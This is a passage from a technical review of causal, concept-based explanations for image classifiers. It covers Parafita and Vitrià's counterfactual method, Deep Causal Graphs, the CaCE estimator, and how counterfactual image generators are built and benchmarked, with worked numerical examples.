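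Parafita and Vitrià also allow weighted averages, which can give more weight to likelier combinations of concepts or to those closer to the original image. They leave the choice to the user, but it changes what the average measures. Likely combinations already appear more often among the samples, so weighting them in proportion to their likelihood counts their frequency twice. In the example, the grey-haired samples would receive 94% of the total weight instead of 80%, and the average would rise from 0.78 to 0.86. Weighting by closeness would lower the average because the original hair was brown. If only the brown-haired samples counted, the average would be 0.3 and the effect would be 0.20, the same as with hair held fixed.

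### Why they leave out abduction

Parafita and Vitrià leave out abduction, the step of a full counterfactual that infers the noise from the observed case. In causal theory, they write, the noise normally stands for small influences left out of the model, so it makes sense to preserve it. In their model, however, the noise is only a way of drawing values from a distribution, and different ways of drawing them give different counterfactuals.

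Their example is a variable whose three categories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. One way to sample it is to draw a number e between 0 and 1, then choose category 1 if e is below p₁, category 2 if e is between p₁ and p₁ + p₂, and category 3 otherwise. If an observed case is in category 1, its e must have been low. When an intervention changes the probabilities but e stays the same, the result leans towards the low-numbered categories only because of how they were numbered.

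For example, suppose young people have brown, blond or grey hair with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities for old people are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. What colour would a brown-haired young person's hair have been if the person had been old?

| How the noise selects a colour | Brown | Blond | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order brown, blond, grey | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Intervals in the order grey, brown, blond | 0% | 0% | 100% |
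| Many tiny intervals, shuffled separately for young and old | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Gumbel-max | 20% | 1% | 79% |

In the first row, brown hair means that e was below 0.5. For an old person, values up to 0.1 give brown, those from 0.1 to 0.2 give blond, and the rest of that range gives grey, so the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. All four rules produce the right proportions of hair colours among young people and among old people, so neither a survey nor an experiment that somehow assigned ages at random could show which rule is correct.

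Parafita and Vitrià note that dividing the range into many tiny intervals for each category removes the bias. This works if the arrangement differs between young and old people, as in the third row, because the original colour then gives no information about the new one.

The fourth row comes from Oberst and Sontag, who encountered the same problem in medical decisions a few months earlier in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). In their numerical example, a different action leaves the probability of outcome 2 at 0.25 and lowers that of outcome 3 from 0.30 to 0.25. Under one ordering of the intervals, a case that ended in outcome 2 would certainly have ended in outcome 3 under the different action, even though that action makes outcome 3 less likely.

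They therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. A case may move from outcome i to outcome j only if the intervention multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. A young person with grey hair would then stay grey in old age, since the probability of grey hair rises fourfold while the others fall. The Gumbel-max rule meets this condition. It adds a random number gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each category's probability and picks the category with the largest sum:

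outcome = the j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

The random numbers stay the same when the probabilities change. The condition rests on intuition, and Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can test it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later work found other rules that satisfy the condition, so it does not determine a unique rule. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) suggest choosing the rule by a numerical criterion instead, such as how little the estimated effects vary.

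### What weak-stability keeps

Parafita and Vitrià avoid choosing a rule by drawing new values for the descendants of the changed concept. They call the resulting property "weak-stability" because only concepts that are not descendants keep their noise, and therefore their values.

In their sprinkler example, this method gives the same answer as a full counterfactual. Rain is not an effect of the sprinkler, so the day stays dry. Rain and the sprinkler fully determine the state of the floor, so there is no random outcome to carry over from the observed case. The two methods differ when a descendant is partly random, as grey hair is.

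Suppose that everyone has a fixed tendency to go grey, so that people who are grey when young would also be grey when old. These are the average scores of young people if they had been old:

| Young person | Share of young people | Score now | If old, hair resampled | If old, full counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 20% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Other hair | 80% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
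| Average | | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The two methods give the same result when averaged over everyone, but different results for each kind of person. When a grey-haired young person is made old, resampling gives a 20% chance that their hair will no longer be grey. A full counterfactual keeps their hair grey and brings their score to 0.90.

The 2019 method therefore computes an interventional average with the non-descendants held at their observed values. Parafita and Vitrià call this a counterfactual, but it is not a full one. Pawlowski and colleagues pointed this out in 2020, writing that the method "performs no abduction step". In *Estimand-Agnostic Causal Query Estimation with Deep Causal Graphs* (2022), Parafita and Vitrià themselves list their 2019 model as covering neither counterfactuals nor unmeasured confounders.

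There is a good case for settling for the average, because the data determine it if the graph is right and has no unmeasured confounders, while they only bound the individual counterfactual. But for the brown-haired young person, resampling gives the same 10%, 10% and 80% as the shuffled intervals, so anyone who reads the result as a statement about that person has in effect chosen the shuffled rule.

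Resampling can also produce a spurious effect when a concept is set to the value it already has. Suppose a young person with grey hair scores 0.70. Setting this person's age to "young" should change nothing, but the method draws a new hair colour, and the average score falls to 0.22. Comparing this average with the original score would give an effect of −0.48. Comparing two interventions, do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), is safer and gives 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

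### One misclassified picture

Parafita and Vitrià found that existing image generators did not meet their requirements, so they tested the method on 3D Shapes, a dataset that made a generator unnecessary. It contains 480,000 computer-drawn pictures of an object in a room, covering every combination of six properties: the hues of the object, wall and floor, the object's shape and size, and the camera angle. When an intervention required a picture with certain properties, the researchers looked it up in the dataset.

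Since the pictures have no causal structure, the researchers invented one. They randomly assigned each picture a hidden "type", which was 1 with probability 40% and 0 with probability 60%. The type influenced other properties, including the hue of the floor. They also computed a brightness, the mean of the floor and wall hues (each from 0 to 1) plus a little noise, and adjusted the picture to match. The classifier had to infer the type from the picture. Because the type is invisible, its effect on the prediction is zero when every other concept is held fixed, but its total effect can be large.

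The researchers then discarded every sample with a brightness outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. This created a spurious correlation between floor and wall hue, neither of which affects the other. If we ignore the noise, samples with a floor hue of 0.2 were kept only if their wall hue was at least 0.6, and samples with a floor hue of 0.8 only if their wall hue was at most 0.4. Because the type influences the floor hue, the wall hue also became correlated with the type.

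Parafita and Vitrià trained a Distributional Causal Graph on all the concepts except the camera angle and compared 10,000 samples from it with 10,000 from the dataset. The fit was good for type and shape but mixed for the continuous concepts, and it was worst for the hues. Hue is circular, so 0 and 1 are the same colour, but they modelled it with a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1. The hues in the dataset also take only a few separate values, which a smooth curve can't reproduce. They suggest using a circular distribution but consider the fit good enough for their purposes.

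To explain an error, Parafita and Vitrià chose one picture of type 0 that the classifier had labelled type 1. They set each concept to each of its possible values in turn, drew 100 samples for each setting, and plotted the average score with an uncertainty band. Only changing the floor hue moved the average score across the boundary between the labels. The picture's floor hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and the classifier would have labelled it correctly had the hue been between 0.6 and 0.9. They conclude that the floor hue caused the error.

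The poor fit of the hues has little effect on this result. When a researcher sets the floor hue, the model doesn't use the hue's estimated distribution, which matters only when an intervention on the type resamples the floor hue. The fit of the brightness matters more, because floor hue affects brightness.

The discarded samples are a more serious problem. The wall hue is not a descendant of the floor hue, so it stays the same when the floor changes. A picture with a floor hue of at most 0.4 could have been kept only if its wall hue was at least about 0.4. Changing the floor hue to 0.9 therefore gives a mean of at least 0.65, outside the permitted range. If the classifier was trained on the selected pictures, it had no examples of such a combination. Parafita and Vitrià warn that when brightness is changed, effects outside the permitted range may be meaningless. Their warning also applies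 to part of the range in which the floor hue corrected the error.

Parafita and Vitrià changed only one concept at a time, so changing two other concepts together might also have corrected the label. They mention that the method can test pairs but leave out such an experiment for lack of space. It is also unclear whether the "error" is a fault in the classifier. If floor hues between 0.2 and 0.4 are more common in type 1, the classifier made a sensible guess about an unusual picture.

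One explained picture from synthetic data is weak evidence that the method works. The researchers wrote the rules that produced the data, so they could have computed the correct effects for thousands of pictures and reported how far the model's estimates were from them. The look-up also supplied perfect images, so the experiment did not test the method's hardest component.

### Deep Causal Graphs

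Parafita and Vitrià introduced a successor, Deep Causal Graphs, in 2020 and described it more fully in *Deep Causal Graphs for Causal Inference, Black-Box Explainability and Fairness* (2021) and the 2022 paper. The biggest change is that each concept's part of the model can perform abduction, which means inferring the noise behind an observed value. It can also draw a value and compute its log-likelihood.

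For a normally distributed concept, inferring the noise means solving the sampling formula for e:

e = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose the sizes of cubes have a mean of 0.9, those of balls have a mean of 1.1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. A cube of size 0.95 has e = 1. If it had been a ball, its size would have been 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.15, because it was large for its shape. The 2019 method would draw sizes around 1.1, regardless of how large the cube was for its shape.

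In the 2022 paper, Parafita and Vitrià fitted a model to 731 days of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using a causal graph that they drew for illustration. Warmer days generally have more rentals, so if a cold day had an average number, something else must have made it busy. Abduction preserves that other influence, and the model therefore predicts that rentals would have been above average if the day had been warm. Resampling would treat the day like any other with the same season, weather and other non-descendants.

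For categories, the new model uses Gumbel noise and infers which noise values could have produced the observed category. Parafita and Vitrià thus make the kind of choice they declined to make in 2019. For the brown-haired young person, the model would give a 79% chance of grey hair, as in the fourth row of the table of hair colours.

They also changed how the model represents continuous concepts. In 2019, the researcher had to pick a family of distributions for each one. Deep Causal Graphs can instead use a normalising flow, a flexible function that turns noise into values and that the model can also run backwards. The log-likelihood then follows from the noise:

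log P(x | direct causes) = log p(e) + log |de/dx|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the noise around that value. A flow can represent several peaks, which a single normal distribution can't. Pawlowski and colleagues proposed the same technique independently at about the same time.

Deep Causal Graphs also relax the assumption of causal sufficiency. A researcher who suspects an unmeasured common cause of two variables can add a hidden variable that affects both. The 2022 version uses one network for the whole graph, masked so that each concept's parameters depend only on its direct causes. This reduces the number of weights and the risk of overfitting.

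Researchers usually estimate a causal effect by deriving a formula for that one question and fitting a model to it. They can instead train a Deep Causal Graph once and use it to answer many questions. Parafita (2023), in *Causality without Estimands*, argues that this makes such models essential for examining black boxes, because examining one may involve a question about every input. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, later used the approach to divide credit among causally related features.

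In the 2021 paper, the researchers test the model on an invented dataset of 6,479 employees. In this dataset, gender affects people's choice of field and their seniority. Parents, more often mothers, sometimes leave work to look after their children, so the older people who remain are mostly men. The researchers represent the resulting link between gender and age with a hidden common cause of both. They then explain a neural network that predicts salaries.

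The network predicts an average salary $4,878 higher for men than for women. When the researchers set everyone's gender to male and then to female, the difference is $3,549. The other $1,329 arises because the men in the data are older. For one woman, the network predicts a salary of $34,551. If she had been a man, the prediction would be $43,077 on average, which is $8,526 higher.

The researchers also trained a second network with a penalty for such differences. The average gap between a person's prediction and the prediction with the other gender fell from $3,883 to $234. The second network explained 68% of the variation in recorded salaries, down from 98%, a drop the researchers consider unavoidable because the recorded salaries contain the bias.

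Parafita and Vitrià guarantee correct answers only for identifiable questions, for which every model with the same graph and observed distribution gives the same answer. The fitted distribution must also be accurate, and they warn that errors accumulate in graphs with many levels. The question behind the $3,549 figure can be identifiable. Abduction makes individual counterfactuals computable, but the data may still not determine them. For example, four rules that fit the data equally well gave four different answers for the hair colour that a brown-haired young person would have had in old age. The woman's $8,526 figure has the same problem, because her field and seniority are effects of gender and the model has to infer the noise behind them.

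The salary network takes tabular input, so new values from the causal graph can go straight into it. For an image classifier, a generator must first turn those values into an image. The 2019 paper described a suitable generator as the only part still missing. Pawlowski and colleagues later included the image itself as a variable in the causal model, and *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) compares generators built on that design.

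## Measuring a concept's effect with generated images

Parafita and Vitrià could look up every changed image because their dataset contained all combinations of its concepts. No dataset of faces or street scenes is that complete, so researchers usually need a generator to make the changed images. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses one to estimate how much a concept affects a classifier, and checks the estimates on artificial datasets where the true effects are known.

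### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal and colleagues describe an image I as the product of its concepts and some noise:

I = g(C, other concepts, noise)

The function g stands for whatever process creates the image. For a yes-or-no concept C and a classifier f, the Causal Concept Effect is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

This measures the concept's effect with all other concepts held fixed, not the total effect that Parafita and Vitrià want to measure.

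The result depends on g as well as on the classifier. Pasting the same cut-out car into every street photograph is much simpler than real traffic, where cars cast shadows and hide other objects, so a classifier might respond differently to the two. The definition also assumes that one concept can change alone, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, such as "indoors" and "outdoors".

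To show why the intervention matters, Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. A classifier had to identify the orientation. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. The researchers could recolour each bar without changing the rest of the image, which let them measure the effect of colour exactly. The effect was 0.00, which means the classifier had learned to ignore colour.

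TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, gave colour a score of 0.76. TCAV takes a layer's activations for images with and without a concept and finds the direction that separates the two groups. Its score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class. If most of the red bars are horizontal, the direction for "red" may also point towards "horizontal", and the score for colour then includes an effect of orientation.

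The figures 0.76 and 0.00 are on different scales, because TCAV counts images and ignores the size of the change. A fairer comparison is the observed difference of 0.21, which is the average output for red bars minus the average for green bars. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would therefore have an observed difference of 0.20, so almost all of the 0.21 comes from the correlation between colour and orientation in the dataset rather than from the classifier's use of colour.

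### Two estimates from an autoencoder

When researchers cannot recolour an object directly, Goyal and colleagues suggest using a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a distribution over short codes, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Both also receive labels for the concept and the class.

The decoder estimate uses only generated images. The researchers draw a random code and generate two images from it, one with the concept label set to 1 and the other with it set to 0. They take the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images and average it over many codes.

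To compute the encoder estimate, the researchers encode a real image, flip the concept label, decode the result and compare the classifier's outputs for the new and original images. This can explain a single prediction. For example, a classifier trained mostly on women with glasses and men without them gave one photograph a probability of 0.88 for "woman". After the VAE removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, so the estimated effect was 0.48.

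Goyal and colleagues compared both estimates with the truth for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with a cut-out object pasted in. The percentages show how many images of each class had the concept (red, or the pasted object):

| Dataset | Horizontal or bathroom | Vertical or shower | True effect | Decoder estimate | Encoder estimate | Observed difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
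| Bars | 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted objects | 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Pasted objects | 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Pasted objects | 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |

The decoder estimate is always within about 0.05 of the true value, but these edits were easy. The pasted object always had the same size and position, so the decoder only had to add one fixed picture.

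The encoder estimate was about half the true effect in both 99/1 datasets. It compares a real image with a generated one, so it includes the classifier's reaction to blur and any other change that the VAE makes to every image. If this reaction is the same for all images, it cancels out when half of them have the concept, because it raises the estimate for some images and lowers it for the others. Half the images in the 99/1 datasets had the concept, so the low estimates probably came from incomplete edits. For example, the code may already contain the bar's colour, which would make the decoder rely less on the colour label. In the 99/50 dataset, about three quarters of the bars were red, so the reaction would not cancel out. This may help explain why the estimate was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

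For handwritten digits in 13 colours, both estimates were within 0.005 of the true effects, which were at most 0.094. Each effect is measured as the change in probability, averaged over the ten digits. In the same experiments, a deep network relied more on colour than a simple one did.

### Checks without a known answer

The true effect is unknown for real photographs, so Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests of the generator. The positive test uses the class label as the concept, because the label should strongly affect any good classifier. For the digits, the estimated effect was 0.152. The maximum is 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. The null test adds a dummy label that is 1 for a random half of the images, so its true effect is zero. The estimate was 0.003.

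Goyal and colleagues stress that a generator can pass both tests and still give wrong estimates. The null test is particularly easy to pass because the dummy label is independent of everything else. A generator that adds cars whenever it adds a bicycle would pass it. A harder test would use a concept that correlates strongly with the class but that the classifier is known not to use, such as colour in the 60/40 bars.

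They also tested a classifier that labels celebrity faces as male or female, with blonde hair as the concept. The photographs come from CelebA, a collection with labels for dozens of attributes. The true effect was unknown, so they used an estimate from a second generator, StarGAN, as a stand-in. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.523, the encoder estimate was 0.513 and the decoder estimate was 0.585.

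This agreement is weak evidence because the StarGAN figure and the encoder estimate both come from comparing a real photograph with an edited one. That method had missed about half the effect for bars and pasted objects. If both generators made incomplete edits, or both made blonde faces more feminine, the two estimates could be similar but wrong.

### What a generator has to do

Parafita and Vitrià had tried several existing generators and found none that suited their method. They concluded with three requirements:

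- The generator must be able to produce any combination of concepts that an intervention can create, even if it is rare in the data.
- When training rewards similarity to the original image, it should consider only properties outside the causal graph, because an intervention may change any of the others.
- Training should include a critic, a network that tries to distinguish generated images from real ones. Otherwise the generator could satisfy a concept classifier with unrealistic images.

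They adapted their causal graph from CausalGAN, which generates images from concept values and random noise but doesn't take an original image as input. If a researcher specifies a beard, CausalGAN can therefore generate a bearded face that looks nothing like the person in the photograph.

Fader Networks and AttGAN start from the original image, which they encode and then decode with new attribute values. Fader Networks apply a critic to the code to remove information about the attributes, while AttGAN applies one to the finished image. Parafita and Vitrià found that both were too sensitive to the balance between preserving the original and making the edit. Image quality also dropped as the models edited more attributes together, which is a problem for interventions because they can affect many concepts at once.

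Their example of a harder problem is a woman with a moustache. Photographs of celebrities include almost none, so a critic trained on them is likely to reject such an image as fake. The generator may then leave out the moustache or make the face more masculine. AttGAN could make this edit, but less reliably as the number of attributes grew. CausalGAN is better suited to it because its causal graph allows the combination.

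If the classifier under study predicts gender, a more masculine face will raise its "man" score, and the explanation will attribute the whole increase to the moustache. Requiring a critic therefore conflicts with requiring rare combinations, unless the critic's realism score does not depend on how common a combination is.

### From autoencoders to diffusion models

In the deep structural causal models that Pawlowski and colleagues proposed in 2020, the image has a noise term of its own, so abduction can apply to it too. As *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* explains, a VAE infers the image's code and then gives every pixel a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. With the new concept values, the same code gives μ* and σ*, and the new pixel is

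x* = μ* + σ* × (x − μ) / σ

For example, a pixel of 0.70 with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10 is one standard deviation above its mean. If the new mean is 0.30 and the new standard deviation is 0.05, the pixel becomes 0.35. The new image therefore keeps details that the code leaves out.

Ordinary VAEs produce blurred faces. In 2023, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replaced them with hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes and preserve more detail. But a hierarchical VAE can reproduce an image so well from its codes that it doesn't apply the new concept values. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) also describes this problem. Researchers correct it by training the model further, using concept classifiers to check whether the requested change is present.

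Most recent generators are diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes editing a photograph by adding enough noise to erase some of its details, then guiding the model towards the desired result as it removes the noise. Another option is inversion, which takes the place of abduction by running the process backwards to find the noise that would have produced the photograph. Researchers then run the process forwards from that noise with new concept values.

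*Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies this to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and trains a smaller network alongside it. An SCM first computes how an intervention changes the other concepts. Each concept's value then enters the model through its own artificial word in the prompt, and an extra training term keeps these words distinct from one another. Without the artificial words and the extra term, adding a beard to a woman also made her face more masculine, whereas the full version produced a bearded woman.

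Other researchers leave the causal reasoning to an existing model. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a model that processes images and text receives the causal graph and works out the new concept values, which then guide Stable Diffusion. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot enforce causal mechanisms inside Stable Diffusion. Pearl's three steps remain the standard procedure in medical imaging. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies them using a newer type of generator, and *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a deep SCM that can also predict missing concept labels.

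### Scoring the generators

No one can photograph the same person with a different age or gender, so benchmarks have no correct image to compare a generated one with. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* scores generated images on four properties instead.

- **Composition** is how well the generator reproduces an image when nothing changes. The distance measure is LPIPS.
- **Effectiveness** is whether the requested concept appears, according to a classifier trained to detect it. For yes-or-no concepts, the F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.
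- **Realism** is how closely the generated images, as a group, resemble real ones. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features that a standard network extracts from both groups.
- **Minimality** is whether the image changed enough to show the new concept but no more than necessary. The measure, Counterfactual Latent Divergence (CLD), compares distances between encoded images.

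*Causal-Adapter* reports these results for CelebA, with a causal graph in which age and gender affect beards and baldness. Lower is better in the last three columns:

| Generator | Age F1 | Gender F1 | Beard F1 | Baldness F1 | Composition (LPIPS) | Realism (FID) | Minimality (CLD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.350 | 0.909 | 0.296 | 0.412 | 0.282 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.654 | 0.949 | 0.441 | 0.611 | 0.122 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
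| GAN | 0.413 | 0.982 | 0.233 | 0.492 | 0.276 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
| Causal-Adapter | 0.585 | 0.999 | 0.521 | 0.588 | 0.017 | 8.2 | 0.310 |

The diffusion model reproduces faces much more accurately than the older generators and makes more realistic ones, but it is not much better at making the requested change. The hierarchical VAE is still better at changing age and baldness. Compared with the hierarchical VAE, Causal-Adapter lowered the FID on brain scans from 74.7 to 9.1, but it lowered the error in the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, only from 0.04 to 0.03.

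*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returns the original image is useless but gets a perfect score for composition. It would also get a perfect score for reversibility, which measures how well undoing a change restores the original. A generator that replaced the person with a stranger could still score well on effectiveness.

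Effectiveness also depends on the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a diffusion model follows its instructions. In a test on 400 faces, raising the scale from 1 to 5 increased Causal-Adapter's F1 score for beards from 0.315 to 0.570 but made the images less realistic. Two researchers using the same generator and classifier could therefore measure different concept effects if they chose different guidance scales.

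### Editing without inversion

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, question whether inversion counts as abduction, which means inferring the noise terms of a stated causal model. Inversion only finds some noise from which a generator reproduces an image. If the generator was trained for other purposes, this noise may not represent the same person when the concept values change.

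They tested a method that skips inversion. It uses a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that is trained on straight paths between an image x and random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0, z is the image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The model V predicts the direction from image to noise at any point on the path, given the concept values. Inversion follows these directions all the way to the noise under the old values and returns under the new ones. The alternative begins at the original image and moves it by the difference between the two predictions:

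change in image = [V(z′, t, new concepts) − V(z, t, old concepts)] × change in t

Here z is the original image with noise added, and z′ is the same point shifted by the edits made so far. The researchers average the difference over several random draws of noise. If the concepts stay the same, the two predictions are equal, so the image does not change.

They compared the two procedures on CelebA with the same unmodified version of Stable Diffusion:

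| Change | F1 with inversion | F1 without | Distance from original with inversion | Distance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Gender | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Baldness | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For age and gender, the inversion-free method made the change about as often and kept the image much closer to the original. For beards and baldness, it often left the face unchanged, so the small distances in those rows don't show that it edits well. Vishnubhatla and colleagues suggest that baldness is too rare in Stable Diffusion's training images for a text prompt to produce it reliably.

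The inversion-free method was more effective for all four concepts with the same amount of compute when it used a small generator trained on CelebA for the study. But this generator often produced similar faces from different originals, and neither effectiveness nor distance from the original revealed the problem.

The researchers tried to enlarge the ventricles in 273 brain scans, with and without inversion. Inversion produced 82.1% of the requested increase, compared with 46.8% without it, but it severely distorted 15 scans, whereas the method without inversion distorted none. After they reversed the change, the distance between the resulting scans and the originals was 0.435 with inversion and 0.047 without it.

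Their tests of older generators show that a single score can be misleading. The hierarchical VAE's images had a nearly perfect FID of 2.2, but its F1 score for age was only 0.246, far below the 0.654 in the earlier benchmark. The model had mostly changed the contrast of the photographs instead of the person's age.

### How far generators meet the 2019 requirements

Realism has improved most. Generated faces now closely resemble real photographs, and large models trained on varied images can generate combinations of features that a critic trained only on celebrity photographs would reject. Generators are also much better at preserving features that the causal graph leaves out, such as the background, though larger edits still preserve less of them.

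Rare combinations remain the weak point. *Causal-Adapter* includes a comparison with three general image editors: Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image-Edit and Flux.1-Kontext-Dev. After each generator had added or removed beards, one classifier checked for the beard and another for the person's gender, which should have stayed the same:

| Generator | Correct beard | Correct gender after the beard edit |
|---|---|---|
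| Causal-Adapter | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 92% | 36% |
| Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | 88% | 44% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 86% | 50% |

The generators usually produced the right beard, but the gender classifier was then right at most half the time. The edits may have made women's faces more masculine and men's more feminine, or they may have changed only the beard, with the classifier relying on beards. Both explanations would fit the same numbers, so these results cannot answer Parafita and Vitrià's original question of how a gender classifier would respond if a woman had a beard. Having people judge the faces with the beard area covered could help distinguish the two explanations.

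### How generator error enters an attribution

Suppose G(x, c) is the image that a generator makes from x with concept value c. The measured effect of changing a concept from "old" to "new" has two parts:

f(G(x, new)) − f(x) = [f(G(x, new)) − f(G(x, old))] + [f(G(x, old)) − f(x)]

The last bracket is the change in the classifier's score caused by regenerating the image without any edit. If a photograph scores 0.10, its unedited copy scores 0.16 and its edited copy scores 0.62, the measured effect is 0.52, but 0.06 of that comes from regeneration. Comparing the two generated images removes this error. The error is zero for the inversion-free method, which returns the original exactly when no concept changes.

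The comparison does not remove errors in the edit itself, and a generator may make only part of the requested change. Suppose a classifier's score rises in proportion to the size of the ventricles, and the requested increase should raise it by 0.50. The measured rise would be about 0.41 with inversion and about 0.23 with the inversion-free method. A researcher who measures the change actually made can correct for this, but only if the classifier's response is proportional.

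A generator may also change features other than the intended one, and it can then give an accurate estimate for one classifier but not for another. For example, a generator meant to turn young people's hair grey might succeed for 80% of them but also give 60% of them wrinkles. For the classifier with an "old" score of 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.6B, where A stands for wrinkles and other marks of age and B for grey hair, the measured effect of grey hair is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.60, which happens to be correct. For a second classifier with a score of 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4B, the same generator gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, although the true effect is 0.40.

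Looking at the images may not expose the error. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, trained a generator to change a classifier's label while keeping the image close to the original. The generator began to change the label by adding noise too faint for people to notice, without changing what the image showed. They fixed this by making the distance between two images reflect the distance between their features in the classifier.

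A generator used to measure a concept's effect should be independent of the classifier under study. If its training rewards changing that classifier's label, it may alter whatever changes the label most easily, and the result is then a poor measure of the concept's effect. Training the generator with concept classifiers can cause a milder version of this problem. According to *Causal-Adapter*, the hierarchical VAE's extra training leaves artefacts that suit those classifiers, and the classifier under study may react to them too. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise other methods for using generators that ignore the classifier's decision boundaries. The criticism is reasonable for contrastive examples, where the aim is to find a change that crosses a boundary, but not for measuring a concept's effect.

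### Changing a concept gradually

Comparing images with and without a concept can miss an effect that rises and then falls. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026) gives the example of a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. A classifier may judge the person older with grey hair but young again with white hair, which is fashionable among young people. If the "old" score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.1, the difference between the first and last images is zero.

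They use an image editor that follows written instructions, such as an instruction to darken a dog's fur, and raise its guidance scale step by step. Their score is the average size of the classifier's response, regardless of direction:

score = (1/n) Σ |rate of change of the output at step i|

In the hair example, the output changes by 0.4 at every step, so the average change is 0.4. A permutation test for a systematic effect recalculates the score 10,000 times with the outputs in random order and checks whether the original order's score stands out.

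In their main experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. They then darkened the fur in an image of a light dog. Both biased classifiers changed their prediction as the fur darkened, while the ordinary one continued to classify the animal as a dog. Darkening the background instead had little effect on any of them.

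The scores separated the classifiers less clearly. For this dog, fur colour scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 with the biased classifiers and 0.0099 with the ordinary one. The ordinary classifier's "cat" output rose as the fur darkened, either because it uses fur colour a little or because the editor also made the dog look more like a cat. The scores differed more when Penzel and Denzler lightened all the dark cats in the test set. The biased classifiers then averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031, and the ordinary one averaged 0.0015. Statistical significance did not help distinguish the classifiers, since even a background score of 0.00006 was significant.

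Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's answer. For the two biased classifiers, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, compared with 68% and 67% for the best saliency method. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the classifier's outputs during the edit, which already show whether the answer changes. The saliency methods had to rely on differences between two maps.

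The approach also works without a generator. In one collection of skin photographs, colourful patches appear beside harmless moles, and a classifier can learn to treat the patches as a sign of health. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer. One network's average score was 0.00531 when trained on photographs with the patches and 0.00061 when trained on photographs without them. The version trained with the patches began to label the melanomas as harmless.

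One test of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, used photographs of toy animals on a turntable. CLIP matched each animal with its correct name best when the toy was side-on to the camera, and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Using real photographs avoids errors from an image generator, but it only works for properties that someone can physically change, such as the direction a toy faces.

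## What the data and the causal graph can settle, and what must be assumed

A face classifier gives an old person with grey hair an "old" score of 0.9. We could ask what the average score would be if everyone were young, or what this person's score would have been if they had been young. If we have the right causal graph and there are no unmeasured confounders, we can calculate the average exactly from a large enough collection of photographs, but we can only narrow this person's score to a range.

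### Effects that observations can determine

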